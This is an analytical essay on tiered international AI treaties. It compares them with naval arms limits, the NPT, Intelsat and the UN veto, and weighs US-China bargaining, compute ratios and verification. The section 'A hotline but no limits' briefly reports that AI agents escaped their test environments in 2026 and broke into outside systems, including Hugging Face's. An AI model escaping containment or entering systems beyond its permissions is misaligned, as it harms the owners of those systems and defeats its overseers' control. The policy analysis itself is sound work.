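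Daley expects AI verification to be harder because each improvement in verification can cause a new problem. Data that reveals a forbidden training run can also reveal how a lab works or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. An inspected state that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, and the demand increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes inspection systems that let the inspected state check what information has left the site, but thinks they would only slow this cycle.

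Daley's example is an agreement between two equals, the United States and China, to declare large training runs. In a tiered treaty, the sharing of secrets could easily be one-sided. If the upper tier ran the inspections and kept its own lab closed, it would learn about everyone else's computing and reveal little about its own. This inequality is milder in the NPT because its inspectors work for an international agency.

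Timing also matters more for AI than for nuclear or naval arms control. If inspectors find a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, closing the data center won't undo the violation. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and penalties agreed in advance.

### Which lessons survive?

Lessons about how governments behave carry over best, because they depend little on the weapon. France and Italy cared most about each other's fleets, and two middle powers below a compute cap could easily care most about each other's compute. Japan left the naval treaties after opponents of the ratio gained control of its navy, and the same could happen in any government that has to justify a lower limit at home. North Korea's case showed that detecting a violation achieves little if the other parties can't agree on a response.

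Two lessons from these treaties apply even more strongly to AI. When a naval treaty limited its battleships, Japan shifted its effort to cruisers. AI developers would have more substitutes, including better algorithms, distillation and running models for longer when they are used. A state can also legally gather what it needs before it leaves a treaty. This is easier with chips than with plutonium, because a state has many ordinary reasons to own chips.

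Withholding nuclear equipment slowed the spread of the bomb when suppliers cooperated. Withholding chips could work similarly as long as only a few firms make them.

Other lessons from these treaties don't apply to frontier AI. The naval powers could fix tonnage limits for a decade, but a compute cap needs regular revision. They also managed without inspectors, whereas an AI treaty would need them. The NPT's offer of peaceful technology is a poor precedent for sharing frontier models, because access to a model helps the user copy it. An AI treaty could more safely offer money or narrow tools, such as software for medical imaging.

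The NPT's argument for restraint is also much weaker when applied to AI. Non-nuclear states could accept five arsenals partly because those arsenals deterred one another, and because each additional nuclear state would have made the world more dangerous. A joint AI lab might have no rival to deter it, and the greatest danger might come from the lab.

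## Would a rival great power accept second place in AI?

China would be the hardest country to fit into a tiered AI regime. Under William MacAskill's joint project, China would stop training frontier models at home in return for, at most, an ordinary member's shares. In 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit on battleships than its main rivals, but it was much closer to them in battleships than China is to the United States in computing power.

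### A hotline but no limits

In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown. Leicht and Singer report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that President Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies start to see similar dangers in their own models.

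Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House on 24 September. A few days earlier, Kevin Allison, an analyst in Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), had predicted a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

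Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far the dialogue covers model testing and incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

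### McGuire's rule

Chris McGuire ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on the day of the September summit, McGuire (2026) argued that a deal governing AI development was extremely unlikely for now and would be unprecedented. In his reading of the record, two rivals limit a strategic weapon only if they are roughly equal overall, or if one has decided it can't win the race and should settle.

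Most of McGuire's cases are American-Soviet treaties between equals. SALT II, START and New START gave both sides identical ceilings. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze missile numbers with the Soviets ahead, but it didn't limit warheads per missile, where the Americans led, so McGuire counts it as preserving parity overall.

McGuire's main example of a rival settling for less is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap all their ground-launched missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. McGuire explains that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

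Neither condition holds in AI. McGuire puts American labs six months to a year ahead and says China still believes it can overtake them. He therefore thinks Washington should first convince Beijing that it can't catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the leaders' May summit in Beijing, he estimates that closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then have so much to fear from American AI that it would welcome talks that put even modest limits on American systems.

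### Did rivals ever sign as unequals?

Katō Tomosaburō accepted a 60 percent ratio for Japan in 1922 because he feared an open race, which mostly supports McGuire. But Japan couldn't afford that race at the time, he could still hope for a better ratio later, and the treaty let any party end it after 1936. A rival might likewise accept second place in AI for a fixed term without accepting it permanently.

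McGuire says that no leader has given up its overall advantage in a strategic technology through an arms control agreement with a weaker rival. Britain fits this claim less well. It had the larger finished fleet in 1922, yet it accepted parity with the United States in that year's naval treaty because it expected to lose its lead anyway. McGuire could answer that his rule covers deals between two states, while the treaty had five parties. Still, the case suggests that a leader will trade away an advantage it doesn't expect to keep. If the United States came to expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up within a decade, it would have a similar reason to bargain early.

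The 1987 missile treaty is a weaker precedent for accepting second place than it looks, because it set the same limit, zero, for both countries. Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the United States did, but he didn't have to defend a lower limit at home. Among McGuire's American-Soviet examples, only SALT I set a lower limit for one side, and that side was the United States. Although the Americans had more warheads, Congress asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

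McGuire's rule is also hard to refute, since we could treat any weaker state's signature as proof that it had given up the race. We have separate evidence of Katō's and Gorbachev's reasoning, but two cases are not many to base a strategy on.

### Using arms control to keep a lead

The United States has tried several times to preserve an advantage through arms control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In the 1971 arms talks, the Soviet Union also refused to let the United States have more missile defense bases than the Soviet Union.

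The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set the same terms for every country, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed it only after a great many tests. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as an attempt to protect the existing powers' monopoly and exploded its first device above ground the next year. An equal rule can preserve a lead if it stops everyone just after the leader has finished, and China objected to the treaty even though it set no lower limit for latecomers.

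SALT I was more successful because it didn't limit warheads, where the United States led, so the Soviet government could sign without conceding inferiority. But this also left the Soviets free to catch up, and within about three years they were fitting several warheads to each of their own, larger missiles.

So a rival is more likely to tolerate another country's lead if the treaty doesn't mention it. But the leader then has no legal protection for that lead.

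### Would a wider gap make China settle?

McGuire's strategy requires China to reach the same conclusion as Gorbachev. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms control weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. The Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American writer brought up Cold War nuclear coordination and the Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A government that draws this lesson could easily respond to a growing American lead by spending more on its own chips.

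Japan's response to American naval strength depended more on who in Tokyo was interpreting it than on the size of the gap between the two navies. In 1921, the prospect of a huge American building program helped Katō accept a limit, but in 1934 a new program gave the officers who had replaced his faction a reason to reject one.

A wider lead could also make the United States less willing to bargain. McGuire expects China to have little leverage in the eventual talks, and by then a president who wants to preserve American leadership might see no reason to accept even modest limits. Waiting also adds safety risk if Amodei is right that developers are already moving too fast.

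McGuire rejects two alternatives. One is to loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it keeps its promises. The other is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He notes that American-Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantial before that crisis but produced a hotline and a test ban within nine months of it. He is right that nobody should plan on a disaster. But this history weakens his rule, because fear of a shared catastrophe led to those agreements even though neither side had won the race.

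### The threat of throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the view that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib would have the United States threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal that doesn't require China to lose. McGuire would instead use pressure to make China accept that it has lost.

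Pressure works as a bargaining tool only if China believes it will end once China agrees to a deal, but export controls meant to preserve an American lead have to stay in place afterward. If Washington used the same controls for both purposes, Beijing would have little reason to believe any promise to lift them.

Threats to restrict trade in general are probably weaker than they used to be. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* explains that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals and magnets. China also seems in no hurry. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that China is strengthening its long-term position rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump.

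Chips give Washington more leverage, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, by McGuire's forecast. But the threat to restrict chip sales may lose force each time Washington uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it may buy under license, while it tries to develop its own supply, though he thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment reposted by Wired-Gov, argues that chip controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

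### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Some American analysts think China's signature on an AI agreement would be worth little. McGuire says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, that it would be unlikely to abide by an AI agreement, and that such an agreement would be impossible to verify. Elly Rostoum, writing with Lewis and Allison, points to a deal from the mid-2010s in which the United States and China agreed to stop hacking each other. She says that whatever force it had is "pretty much gone".

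The hacking deal is a good reason to be wary of promises that nobody can check. It is less relevant to an agreement on the number of chips at declared sites, because inspectors could already check that. Limits on what the chips compute would be closer to impossible to check.

The argument is also in tension with McGuire's own account of China's long-standing refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States. If China could cheat safely, it would have every reason to sign, get the United States to slow down, and carry on in secret. Its refusal suggests that Chinese leaders expect limits to restrict them, or inspections to expose them.

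Cheating by the stronger power could do more damage. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each hides a tenth of what it has. China's hidden chips would equal about 1 percent of the American total, while America's would equal 90 percent of China's total. China would therefore have good reason to insist on inspections in the United States. This comparison applies to limits on total computing power, but under a low cap on individual training runs, even a small hidden stock could matter.

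The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an AI slowdown needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Japan and the United States both built warships heavier than they declared, but the naval limits held as long as each government preferred them to an arms race.

### Five to three, or nine to one?

In 1921 Charles Evans Hughes's rule of basing naval limits on existing strength produced a ratio of 5 to 3 between the United States and Japan. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about 9 to 1. A freeze based on Hughes's rule would therefore give China about 0.56 units of computing power for every 5 the United States had.

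The estimate is uncertain. The 2025 figures that Abecassis and colleagues cite imply a ratio of only 5 to 1, though American companies may have pulled further ahead since then. Smuggled and rented chips also make China's total hard to measure. Even at 5 to 1, China's share would be a third of Japan's.

As with the battleships, the ratio also depends on what the negotiators count:

| Measure | United States to rival | Rival's share of the US level |
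|---|---|---|
| AI computing power produced in 2026 | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| Total AI computing power | 9 to 1 | 11% |
| Computing power of a leading lab | 3.5 to 1 | 29% |
| Research speed of a leading lab | 1.9 to 1 | 53% |
| Japan's battleship ceiling, 1922 | 5 to 3 | 60% |

The production figure is McGuire's and the other AI figures are Parrack's. The national ratio is larger than the ratio between labs, as we would expect if the United States has more large developers. Research speed differs less than computing power because researchers can't divide all their work into parallel experiments. Parrack's numbers imply that speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

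Each government would clearly prefer a different measure. American negotiators could say that they were simply counting chips, as Hughes counted ships. The Chinese could answer that research speed is the right measure because the treaty is meant to slow research, and that this measure puts China close to Japan's old naval ratio.

Japan's 60 percent was also generous compared with the size of its economy. China's economy is more than 60 percent the size of America's at market exchange rates, so a share of 11 percent would be far below what it could afford. Katō's reasoning therefore applies less well to China. Japan lacked the money for a race, whereas China mainly lacks advanced chips, a shortage its leaders can hope to overcome.

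Chinese leaders could still fear that waiting would make their position worse. Suppose American firms add as much computing power this year as they already have, and China adds only what McGuire expects it to produce, 2 percent of that amount. The American lead in computing power would grow from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1. A Chinese government that expected this to continue would do better to accept a freeze now. But McGuire's evidence suggests that China still expects to catch up.

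### What could China get in return?

The freeze on Pacific fortifications helped compensate Japan for accepting a ratio ten percentage points lower than it wanted. China would need compensation for a shortfall of 49 points measured against the ratio Japan accepted, or 89 points measured against parity.

Trade concessions look too small to persuade China to accept second place in AI. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* (2026) describes a proposal for mutual tariff cuts as the most concrete result of the September summit, and estimates that the cuts could raise China's exports by $11 billion a year. China exports well over $3 trillion of goods annually, so the gain would be about 0.3 percent.

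The closest equivalent to the fortifications freeze would be a limit on how the United States could use its AI against China. For example, each country could promise not to use AI agents to attack the other's power grid or military networks. The naval freeze worked because Japan could see whether the Americans were building a base at Guam. A promise about cyberattacks is much harder to check, as it was with the hacking deal. The Shenzhen agreement on human control of military AI also limits use, but it applies equally to both countries and does nothing to compensate China for a lower ceiling.

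A treaty could also offer China a better ratio over time. If the American total stayed frozen, China would need 5.4 times its present computing power to reach 60 percent of it. Its ceiling would have to rise by 18 percent a year to get there in ten years. China might manage this without buying American chips. If American firms are doubling their computing power this year, Chinese chip output equal to 2 percent of what they add would increase China's stock by about 18 percent. Chinese output would have to keep growing at that rate, and China would also need to replace old chips.

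A schedule like this has advantages over the naval treaty, which held Japan to 60 percent unless the other powers agreed to amend it. An AI treaty could make each increase depend on successful inspections, so that China would lose something by cheating. The difficulty is that the United States would have to stand still for a decade while China grew, and a future Congress could stop the process at any point. China would probably want some of the increase at the start, since it would have no way to enforce the rest.

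### Restraining mostly the leader

An agreement could also set equal limits on research and leave the use of AI unrestricted. Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its main advantage, which is its computing power rather than its lead of a few months. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI throughout its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

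Parrack mainly discusses what the United States could do alone, but the same arithmetic could be applied to a treaty that forbids any lab to use more computing power for research than the leading Chinese lab uses now. At 3.5 to 1, the leading American lab would have to cut its research computing by about 71 percent. The Chinese lab would cut nothing at first, but it would give up the right to expand. China would get formal parity in research, while the United States would keep its chips and, as in SALT I, a lead in something the treaty doesn't limit.

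AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that could be a first step. The US government would order a temporary pause in improving frontier models and could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing ones. If China copied the pause, the two governments could turn it into an agreement. If China didn't, the United States could resume, but it would have lost some of its lead.

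American opponents would say that equal research limits give away too much, because the US lead in models might shrink, especially if Chinese companies kept copying American systems. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, and would presumably want to keep a lead in research as well. Parrack replies that the lead is partly an illusion as long as China can steal or distill American models, and that a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security.

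China would object that the United States could switch its other chips to research at any time, since the same processors can run a model for customers or help train the next one. With 8.5 units in reserve, the United States could go from equality to an overwhelming advantage almost immediately, whereas the American navy of the 1920s needed years to build the ships it was allowed. Inspectors would have to tell research from ordinary use inside working data centers, which is the kind of verification governments are least able to do today. Until they can, China might prefer a limit on the chips themselves, but that would reopen the argument over the 9 to 1 ratio.

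## What made unequal limits last?

The Washington Naval Treaty was in force for a little over 13 years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted 56 so far. Both set stricter limits on some parties than on others, so inequality alone can't explain why only one of them ended.

| Feature | Washington Naval Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Ratio, set mainly by existing fleets | Status, set by a test before 1967 |
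| Strongest lower-tier members | Japan, France, Italy | West Germany, Japan |
| Payment to the lower tier | A freeze on Pacific fortifications, for Japan | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate on disarmament |
| Outside security guarantees | None for Japan, which swapped its British alliance for a pact to consult | American or Soviet protection for many members |
| Inspection | None | International inspectors, for the lower tier |
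| Coverage of substitutes | Carriers capped, but no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines | All nuclear explosives, but no missiles or conventional arms |
| Term | Any party could end it from the end of 1936 | 25 years, then permanent |
| Route upward | A better ratio at a later conference, if everyone agreed | None |

### Which differences mattered?

The lack of inspectors probably didn't end the naval treaty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists arms control treaties back to 1868 and shows no verification provision for any signed before 1959. Japan built some cruisers heavier than it declared, but it left the treaty openly, and its two years' notice gave the other governments more warning than most inspectors could have. The NPT needs inspectors more, because a nuclear weapons program is much easier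 to hide than a battleship.

The chance to move up doesn't explain the difference either. Japan could hope for a better ratio, and in 1930 it got one for most smaller ships. The NPT gives lower-tier states no way to move up, yet nearly all of them have stayed in the treaty.

Security guarantees are a better explanation. Japan was a great power with no ally to protect it, so a smaller navy meant less security. The NPT's lower tier also included strong industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, but the United States protected both. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find no clear case of great powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have done so because a great power could protect them better than their own weapons could.

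Under both treaties, countries in the lower tier had a substitute for the restricted weapons. Those short of battleships could build cruisers and keep competing with the upper tier. But countries without nuclear weapons had a reason to stay on good terms with the upper tier, because they could rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

The exit rules also mattered, though less than they seem to. If the naval treaty had used the NPT's rule, Britain and the United States would still have been bound after Japan withdrew and began building more battleships, so they would surely have withdrawn too. The naval treaty needed all three of its largest members, while the NPT could survive the loss of a small one.

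The NPT may also have lasted because it had time to grow stronger. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, and export controls and tougher inspections followed over the next two decades. The naval powers also added limits to their treaty system in 1930, but by then Japan's government was losing control of its navy.

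### A condition for staying

These differences fit into a simple condition. A lower-tier state has reason to stay below the line as long as

B + R + S ≥ G − P

B is the value of the benefits a state receives under the treaty, R is the value of its rivals' restraint, and S is the value of security guarantees. G is what the state would gain by exceeding its limit, and P is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. P includes sanctions or an attack but excludes the loss of B, R or S, to avoid counting them twice.

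Other states' restraint gives a state a reason to keep to its limit only if breaking the limit would end that restraint. Japan lost all of it by leaving the naval treaties, whereas a state that leaves the NPT can keep most of its neighbors' restraint, at least at first. The NPT therefore depends more on guarantees and penalties.

All five values are a government's own estimates. Japan's leaders valued American restraint much less in 1934 than their predecessors had in 1922, so a change of government can make the condition fail even if the treaty's terms stay the same.

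The next table uses invented numbers for a country below a compute cap. The penalty of 4 could represent a 40 percent chance of sanctions that would lower the country's payoff by 10.

| Invented values | At signing | Frontier AI becomes more valuable | The country falls too far behind to threaten the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits (B) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Rivals' restraint (R) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
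| Security guarantees (S) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Value of staying** | **7** | **8** | **4** |
| Gain from crossing (G) | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Expected penalty (P) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Net gain from crossing** | **6** | **10** | **5** |
| Result | Stays | Crosses | Crosses |

A growing lead can break the condition in two ways. In the middle column, the joint lab's progress shows everyone how much frontier AI is worth. The lab shares a little more than before, but it would have to double the original benefits, from 3 to 6, to keep the country in. In the last column, the country has little hope of catching up, so crossing the limit is worth less to it. But the leader no longer fears a crossing and stops sharing benefits, so the country builds its own systems because they are still useful.

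Nuclear weapons caused less trouble of this kind. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, another warhead adds little. American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously after 1968, but this didn't make a first bomb much more valuable to Sweden. The same paper argues that non-proliferation would work well for AI if the incentive to take risks levels off in a similar way, but would not be enough if it doesn't.

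Security guarantees can also lose their value. Robichaud recounts that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but later invaded it. A country deciding whether to give up frontier AI in return for another country's protection would consider that example.

Drafters could try to reduce what a party gains by exceeding its limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two blocs and concludes that its stability depends on how much defecting first improves a bloc's chance of winning the AI race. The paper notes that an agreement based only on verification may look less stable, because a party could defect suddenly. Limits built into the chips would slow defection, but that technology is still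 years away.

### Paying in knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examine what the lower tier receives for accepting its limits. They model a technology race between a leader and a laggard, in which each side's work also creates risks for the other. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Each side keeps to the deal, without a court to enforce it, because the other could go back to racing.

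They find that when winning is very valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Another invented example shows why. Suppose winning is worth 60 to either side, and research is worth another 3 to the laggard even if it loses. When the leader shares knowledge, it loses half as much as the laggard gains, and it can safely share at most 20 units' worth.

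| Laggard's chance of winning | Least the laggard would accept | Most the leader would share | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27 | 20 | No |
| 15% | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| 2% | 4.2 | 2.4 | No |

If the laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning the race, it would rather race than accept anything the leader can safely offer. If its chance is only 2 percent, the leader isn't worried enough to offer much. If the leader's advantage grows after the two sign, they can move from the middle row to the bottom one without either of them cheating.

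Stafford and Trager also explain why a leader can sometimes secure a deal by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, until it can no longer credibly threaten to resume racing and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains don't require perfect monitoring by either side.

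This makes it harder to design compensation for lower-tier states in an AI regime. Money and narrow tools are the safest things for a joint lab to share, but they are less credible as a long-term promise because they don't preserve the lower tier's ability to compete. One compromise would be to let lower-tier states keep their own chips and researchers for work below the cap, though that would also shorten the time they would need to exceed the cap.

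The model has only two players, while a tiered regime would have many countries that could never threaten the leader. By its logic, China might get a good offer and Kenya almost nothing. The NPT at least promised civilian nuclear technology to every member.

### A penalty that shrinks with time

The threat of punishment deters a state only if others can respond before it gets what it wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond shrinks when two AI powers pause development but keep adding chips. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as the gap closes.

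If computing power doubles every six months during the pause, a follower that secretly resumes after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one side. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

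These figures come from assumed payoffs and a scenario, so the exact months mean little. The model covers an equal pause rather than a tiered regime, but the mechanism should apply to both. A lower-tier state with a growing stock of chips could build a forbidden system faster each year, so the expected penalty falls even if the sanctions stay the same. A treaty that limited the growth of chip stocks as well as training could slow that decline.

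Gan also finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A rising ceiling might persuade China to accept a lower starting point, but it would also increase the monitoring needed to deter Chinese cheating.

### Intelsat's temporary inequality

Intelsat is the model for MacAskill's plan. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, in 1964 the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite system alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realized they couldn't, and settled for the best deal available.

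The interim agreements allocated votes by expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

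The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would improve Europe's bargaining position. The United States cared most about early choices, especially which type of satellite to build, so it was willing to trade later influence for control at the start.

Negotiations began on time in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, regardless of how much the United States used the system. They also transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. Intelsat lasted another 28 years as an intergovernmental body, until governments privatized it in 2001. By then, competition had forced prices down and the end of the Cold War had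 removed much of America's reason for supporting it.

Intelsat's move from interim to permanent agreements is a good precedent for inequality that shrinks on a schedule, but the new terms also weakened its monopoly. The interim agreements had ruled out separate regional satellite systems, while the permanent ones included a procedure for approving them. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with several. Extra frontier AI labs might be dangerous in a way that extra satellite networks were not. If lower-tier states gain bargaining power, they may well ask for the right to build their own AI systems, and granting it could end the safety regime around a joint lab even if the lab itself survived.

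Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

### The veto that never shrank

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) names the founding of the United Nations as another important case study for an AI agreement. The UN Charter of 1945 gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council and let each veto any non-procedural decision. Smaller countries objected, but the great powers would not join without the veto.

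The UN Security Council veto is still in place after 81 years. UN members enlarged the Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965 but gave the new seats no veto. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan have campaigned for permanent seats for more than 20 years without success. Any amendment to the Charter needs the approval of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so each of the five can protect its own veto.

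Intelsat's history suggests that an unequal institution must become more equal to survive, but the Security Council's history suggests otherwise. This may be because their lower-tier members had different alternatives. Intelsat's European members were learning to build satellites, and the United States had promised them new terms. A country that leaves the UN loses its seat in the General Assembly and gets no closer to a veto, so its gain from crossing the line is close to zero.

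The Charter also doesn't restrict weapons or research by tier, so ordinary members give up much less than they would under a compute cap. And although the Security Council has lasted, the veto has often kept it from acting, as it did when China opposed measures against North Korea in 1993.

A tiered AI regime could resemble either institution. If other countries can develop frontier AI themselves, the upper tier will probably have to share more power, as the United States did in Intelsat. If the joint lab's lead becomes impossible to close, the inequality could last, as the veto has, because the other countries would have no alternative. Such a regime might be stable, but the lower tier's acceptance would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

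### Giving a reason for the line

Drafters of an AI treaty could explain why they set the cap where they did, for example by naming the dangerous abilities they expect above it. The NPT's cut-off date has no such explanation, which is why the charge of "nuclear apartheid" is hard to answer. With a stated reason, lower-tier states would know what evidence could raise the cap. They could also gain a way into the upper tier if the treaty admitted any state that met the same safety standard as the joint lab.

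Governments can dispute the reason given for unequal limits. Hughes avoided this in 1921 by basing the limits on each navy's existing ships. If a safety standard determined which countries could develop frontier AI, every ambitious government would be tempted to claim that it had met the standard, and each successful claim would add another frontier developer.

When danger is the reason for unequal limits, a treaty's success can also weaken that reason. Emery-Xu and his co-authors observe that as the threat recedes, excluded states and companies that want to sell to them press harder to relax controls. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict committee that had controlled Western exports to the Soviet bloc. If a cap prevented every disaster, it might look unnecessary within a few years.

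I would still expect a stated reason to help, provided that a technical body outside the joint lab judged the evidence.

### Delivering benefits on a schedule

A treaty could specify what the lower tier receives each year, such as money, time on the lab's computers or new medical tools. The NPT sets no amounts for its exchange of civilian technology, so members can't easily tell when a supplier has fallen short. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both encourage participation by supporting peaceful uses. It adds that an AI agency may attract better technical staff if it supports peaceful uses as well as policing violations.

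A fixed schedule has two serious weaknesses. First, the lab might have nothing it could safely release on the due date, and lower-tier states would then press it to choose between breaking its promise and taking a risk. Second, a schedule that looks generous at signing can soon look small. In the first invented example, benefits rose by a third and the country still had reason to leave. Drafters could instead set payments as a share of the lab's income, so they would grow with its success. That would help only if the lab couldn't hide income or stop paying once it was far ahead.

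### Checking the upper tier

An AI treaty could avoid the vagueness of Article VI by requiring the joint lab to do things that outsiders can check, such as report each large training run in advance, devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, or stop when a model fails a named test. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both sides makes the agreement last 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive.

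The usual objection to inspection is that it exposes secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame this problem for many failures of arms control. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that limits work best when a technology's military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart and the rest of the economy hardly uses it. AI's military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart, and it is widely used in the economy. Hatz describes a similar problem with advanced nuclear safety devices, which rivals could share only with close technical cooperation and considerable trust.

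The objection is strongest against letting inspectors see model weights or training methods. It is weaker against counting the chips the lab assigns to safety work, although that would also reveal something about the lab's plans.

Finding a violation also achieves little if the upper tier decides what happens next. *Governing dual-use technologies* points out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can only report violations to the Security Council. An AI treaty could instead penalize the lab automatically for failing its duties. For example, an independent bank could hold part of the founders' money and pay it to the lower tier if the lab missed a report. A leading country might refuse to sign such a treaty, or might decide that secrecy is worth the fine.

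### Fixing a date for revision

A fixed date for revisiting the terms gives lower-tier states a reason to wait for better ones instead of leaving, as it did in Intelsat. Under Gan's model, the date should probably be early, because the model's main example lasts little more than a year and a half.

Setting a date for review may accomplish nothing by itself. The UN Charter put a conference to review its terms on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it never has. Meanwhile the Charter stays in force, which suits the countries with vetoes. A treaty with a review date therefore also needs to specify what happens if the parties can't agree.

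Revision also helps whichever side has grown stronger. In Intelsat's case that was Europe, but in AI it could be the leader, which might use the conference to demand a larger share. Drafters could prevent this by requiring most of the lower tier to approve any revision that reduces its votes or benefits. This rule should not cover the cap itself, because the parties may need to lower it quickly if models turn out to be more dangerous than expected. The joint lab would then have to accept a lower limit too, so that the others believe the danger is the real reason for the change.
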